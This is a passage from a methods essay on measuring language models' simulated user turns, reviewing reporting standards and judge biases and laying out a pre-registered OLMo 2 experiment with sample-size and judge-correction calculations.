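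Shekkizhar and colleagues already report much of this. They identify the software container and the GPU type. They also give the rule for shortening answers, which removes the last quarter of the tokens or the last 25, whichever is more. That rule matters because a 40-token solution loses more than half its text. But they describe their chat templates only as modified, so readers can't tell from the paper whether the gpt-oss header was complete.

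Publishing every generated turn would let other researchers apply a new judge or look for a formatting fault without repeating the experiment. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared format for evaluation results, has fields for generation settings and individual outputs.

### How far existing standards reach

*Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that gave language models synthetic personas. Only 35% discussed whether the personas represented a real population. In 60%, the setting was unlike ordinary use. Some of these told the model that a person was politically liberal, which real users seldom do.

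Their checklist covers defining the task and the population, saying where the personas came from, judging how realistic the interaction is, sharing code and data, and comparing results across social groups. This suits instructed user simulation, but in bare user-turn generation nobody specifies a persona, and the experiment measures what kind of person the model writes. The checklist also has no items on role headers, decoding or stopping rules.

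*MirrorBench* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for human-likeness in which models play the users from 795 real conversations in four public datasets. Three measures compare the variety of the simulators' vocabulary with that of real users, and three rely on a judge model. Each simulator receives a two-to-four-sentence description of the real user's aim, manner and tone, which another model wrote from the original conversation.

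The scores depend heavily on that description. On one dataset, removing it cut GPT-4o's similarity to the real user from 0.554 to 0.156, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 0.446 to 0.018. A bare user turn has no description, so it would probably score badly even if some other real person might write exactly the same thing.

The choice of judge also affects the results. In one measure, the judge compares a real conversation with a simulated one and picks the more human user, so a perfect imitation would win half the time. On ClariQ, a dataset built around clarifying questions, Claude 4 Sonnet had a win rate of 0.838 when simulating the user from only a short topic phrase. A rate that high means the judge's criteria for a human user don't match the humans in the data. The judge was also Claude 4 Sonnet, so it may have been favouring its own style. With GPT-4o always simulating the user, similarity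 scores ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 depending on the judge.

Hathidara and colleagues include controls in which the judge compares a conversation with itself. These can reveal inconsistent judging, but not a bias toward polished writing, because the two copies are equally polished. Comparing messages from two different people in the same situation would better estimate the score a real human would get. Hathidara and colleagues' checks against human ratings are more reassuring, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.70 for similarity and 0.53 to 0.67 for the choice between two users.

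*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) is a general standard that covers more of the technical details. Each of its 14 items received more than two-thirds of the votes in a panel of 80 experts. Authors should report the exact model version, settings, prompts and system instructions, and describe any human validation and later processing of the outputs. Conversation transcripts, the reasons for a prompt's design and comparisons with other models fell short of the threshold and are optional.

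Reporting the exact prompt is not enough for user turns, because the template adds to it. For example, a completed copy of the checklist in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations can worsen distributional fit* (2026) lists no "researcher-specified system message" under system instructions. That answers the item, but a reader still doesn't know whether the provider added its own message.

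*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires researchers whose software builds prompts to document the code or rules that assemble them. For a chat model, this should include the template. The guidelines also suggest logging changes to each prompt. If the experimenter prefills the user turn, the log would show how many openings they tried.

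The most detailed advice on running tests comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government members including the United States, Britain and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends keeping full logs, running several trials per item, tuning prompts on separate data and checking judges against people. It also warns that a wrongly configured chat template can change a model's behaviour in ways that aren't obvious from the average scores.

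The guidance recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores. This won't work for user turns because developers rarely publish scores for them. Ordinary benchmark scores can't fill the gap, because the assistant header can be correct when the user header is wrong. The guidance also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which covers most user-turn experiments.

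None of these documents lists the full token string or the counts of every label as items to report. Published reports often omit even basic details. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the reports lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as the temperature or the prompt template.

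### A test of whether user turns became more assistant-like

The claim that post-training made a model's user turns more assistant-like is a useful example because testing it requires most of these controls. OLMo 2 13B suits the test because its base model, final chat model and the versions in between are all public.

The main hypothesis is that the chat model writes assistant-like user turns at least five percentage points more often than the base model, in both the standard template and a plain transcript. A second hypothesis is that the increase is larger in user turns than in other text. If it isn't, the assistant's style may have spread to everything the model writes.

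A turn counts as assistant-like if its writer offers help, answers the user's question, or plans how to answer it. Politeness and tidy lists don't count. The experimenter publishes this definition and the exclusion rules before generating anything.

**Conditions.** The test uses 600 conversations recorded after OLMo 2's training, each with a question, an assistant's answer and the person's real next message. Both models receive the same questions and answers and write the next message in each format. They also continue 600 forum posts on the same subjects, with no role headers. Each model therefore produces three sets of texts.

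Each model writes five texts per conversation or post at temperature 1, without top-p. Generation stops at the end-of-turn token in the standard template and at the next speaker's name in the transcript. The base model may never write an end-of-turn token, and a longer text has more chances to sound like an assistant, so the judge sees only the first 100 tokens of each text.

Copies of an earlier message get their own label and still count toward the total. Without that label, a copy of the assistant's answer would look like a takeover when it might only be repetition. The judge scores the real next messages in the same way, without knowing which are real.

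**Sample size.** Suppose 5% of the base model's user turns are assistant-like and 10% of the chat model's. For a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

(1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 580

independent turns. Five turns from one conversation are not independent. If K is the number of conversations, m the number of turns from each and ρ the correlation between turns from the same conversation, they are worth

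K m / [1 + (m − 1) ρ]

independent turns. With ρ = 0.3, the 3,000 turns in each set are worth about 1,360, which looks like more than enough. A small pilot on other conversations would show whether the assumed rates and correlation are realistic.

The judge's mistakes use up much of that margin. If it wrongly flags 2% of the base model's ordinary turns but 7% of the chat model's, perhaps because they are tidier, a five-point difference will appear where none exists. People therefore need to label some turns from every set, without knowing which model wrote them, and the experimenter calculates

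corrected rate = judge's rate on all turns + (people's rate − judge's rate on the labelled turns).

This is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, one of the techniques that the International Network suggests for judge models. With two labelled texts per conversation or post, the study needs 7,200 labels, which would take 60 hours at half a minute each. This labelling limits the study much more than computing does. If the judge agrees with people 94% of the time, the study has a little over a 90% chance of detecting a five-point increase in each format. It has only about a 75% chance of detecting a five-point gap between the increase in user turns and the increase in forum posts.

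The main result is the difference between the two models' corrected rates, calculated separately for each format. The experimenter gets a 95% interval for this difference by repeatedly resampling whole conversations rather than single turns.

A second analysis can use a mixed model, a regression that gives each conversation its own baseline:

log-odds(assistant-like) = α + β × chat + γ × template + δ × (chat × template) + cᵢ

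Here chat is 1 for the chat model and template is 1 for the standard template, so β measures the effect of post-training in the plain transcript, and δ measures how much larger or smaller that effect is in the template. The effect of conversation i is cᵢ. In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards agency, used this kind of regression model on results from 22 language models and found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression.

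If the interval for the increase lies wholly below five points in either format, the main hypothesis is wrong. An interval that includes both zero and five points would be inconclusive.

An increase that appeared only in the standard template would be weak support, because the base model never learned that format and may write too incoherently in it to sound like anyone. If forum posts changed as much as user turns, there would be no reason to say the assistant had taken over the user in particular. If real people's messages scored as high as the chat model's, the definition would include something people also do, and the experimenter would need a better one.

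If there is a clear increase, testing the versions in between could show whether it came from supervised fine-tuning or a later stage. The finding would still be limited to OLMo 2. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that independent teams run the same specification on different model families. Repeating this design on another family would require little more than a new template and a new base model.

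### Models that don't allow user-turn continuation

An outside researcher couldn't run this test on a commercial model whose provider adds the assistant header automatically and doesn't offer the base model. Typing a user header into the message wouldn't help, because the provider's software normally treats it as ordinary text, so the model still replies as the assistant.

Some claims can be tested without the user header. A chat interface is enough for instructed simulation. Auditors looking for secrets can use transcripts or, where the provider allows it, partly written replies, which worked about as well as user turns or better on open models. But testing whether the assistant has taken over the user's turn requires text that the model didn't write as the assistant, which a chat interface can't supply.

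Researchers could test how well instructed simulation substitutes for bare generation by running both on a dozen open-weight models and checking whether the models rank in the same order under both. If they do, instructed simulation gives a rough idea of how a closed model compares with others. The comparison would still be rough because companies may train closed models differently, and because a dozen models from three or four families provide much less evidence than a dozen unrelated ones.

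The developer can also run the test itself, as Anthropic did when it had Claude write the result of a coin flip. Outside researchers could write the script, register their predictions and receive the generated turns, or at least the counts of each label. They could also ask the developer to include an open-weight model in the same run, then run their own copy of that model and compare the results. If the results differed, they would know to look for a difference in the template or settings before interpreting the closed model's results.

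Researchers may not be able to control the version or settings of a closed model. Feuerriegel and colleagues point out that access can change without notice and that some models, including GPT-5, no longer let users set the temperature. Researchers can record the dates and the full version name, and run a fixed set of prompts at the beginning and end of the study. If the answers change by more than the usual variation between runs, the provider has probably changed something, and results from different weeks should not be averaged together.
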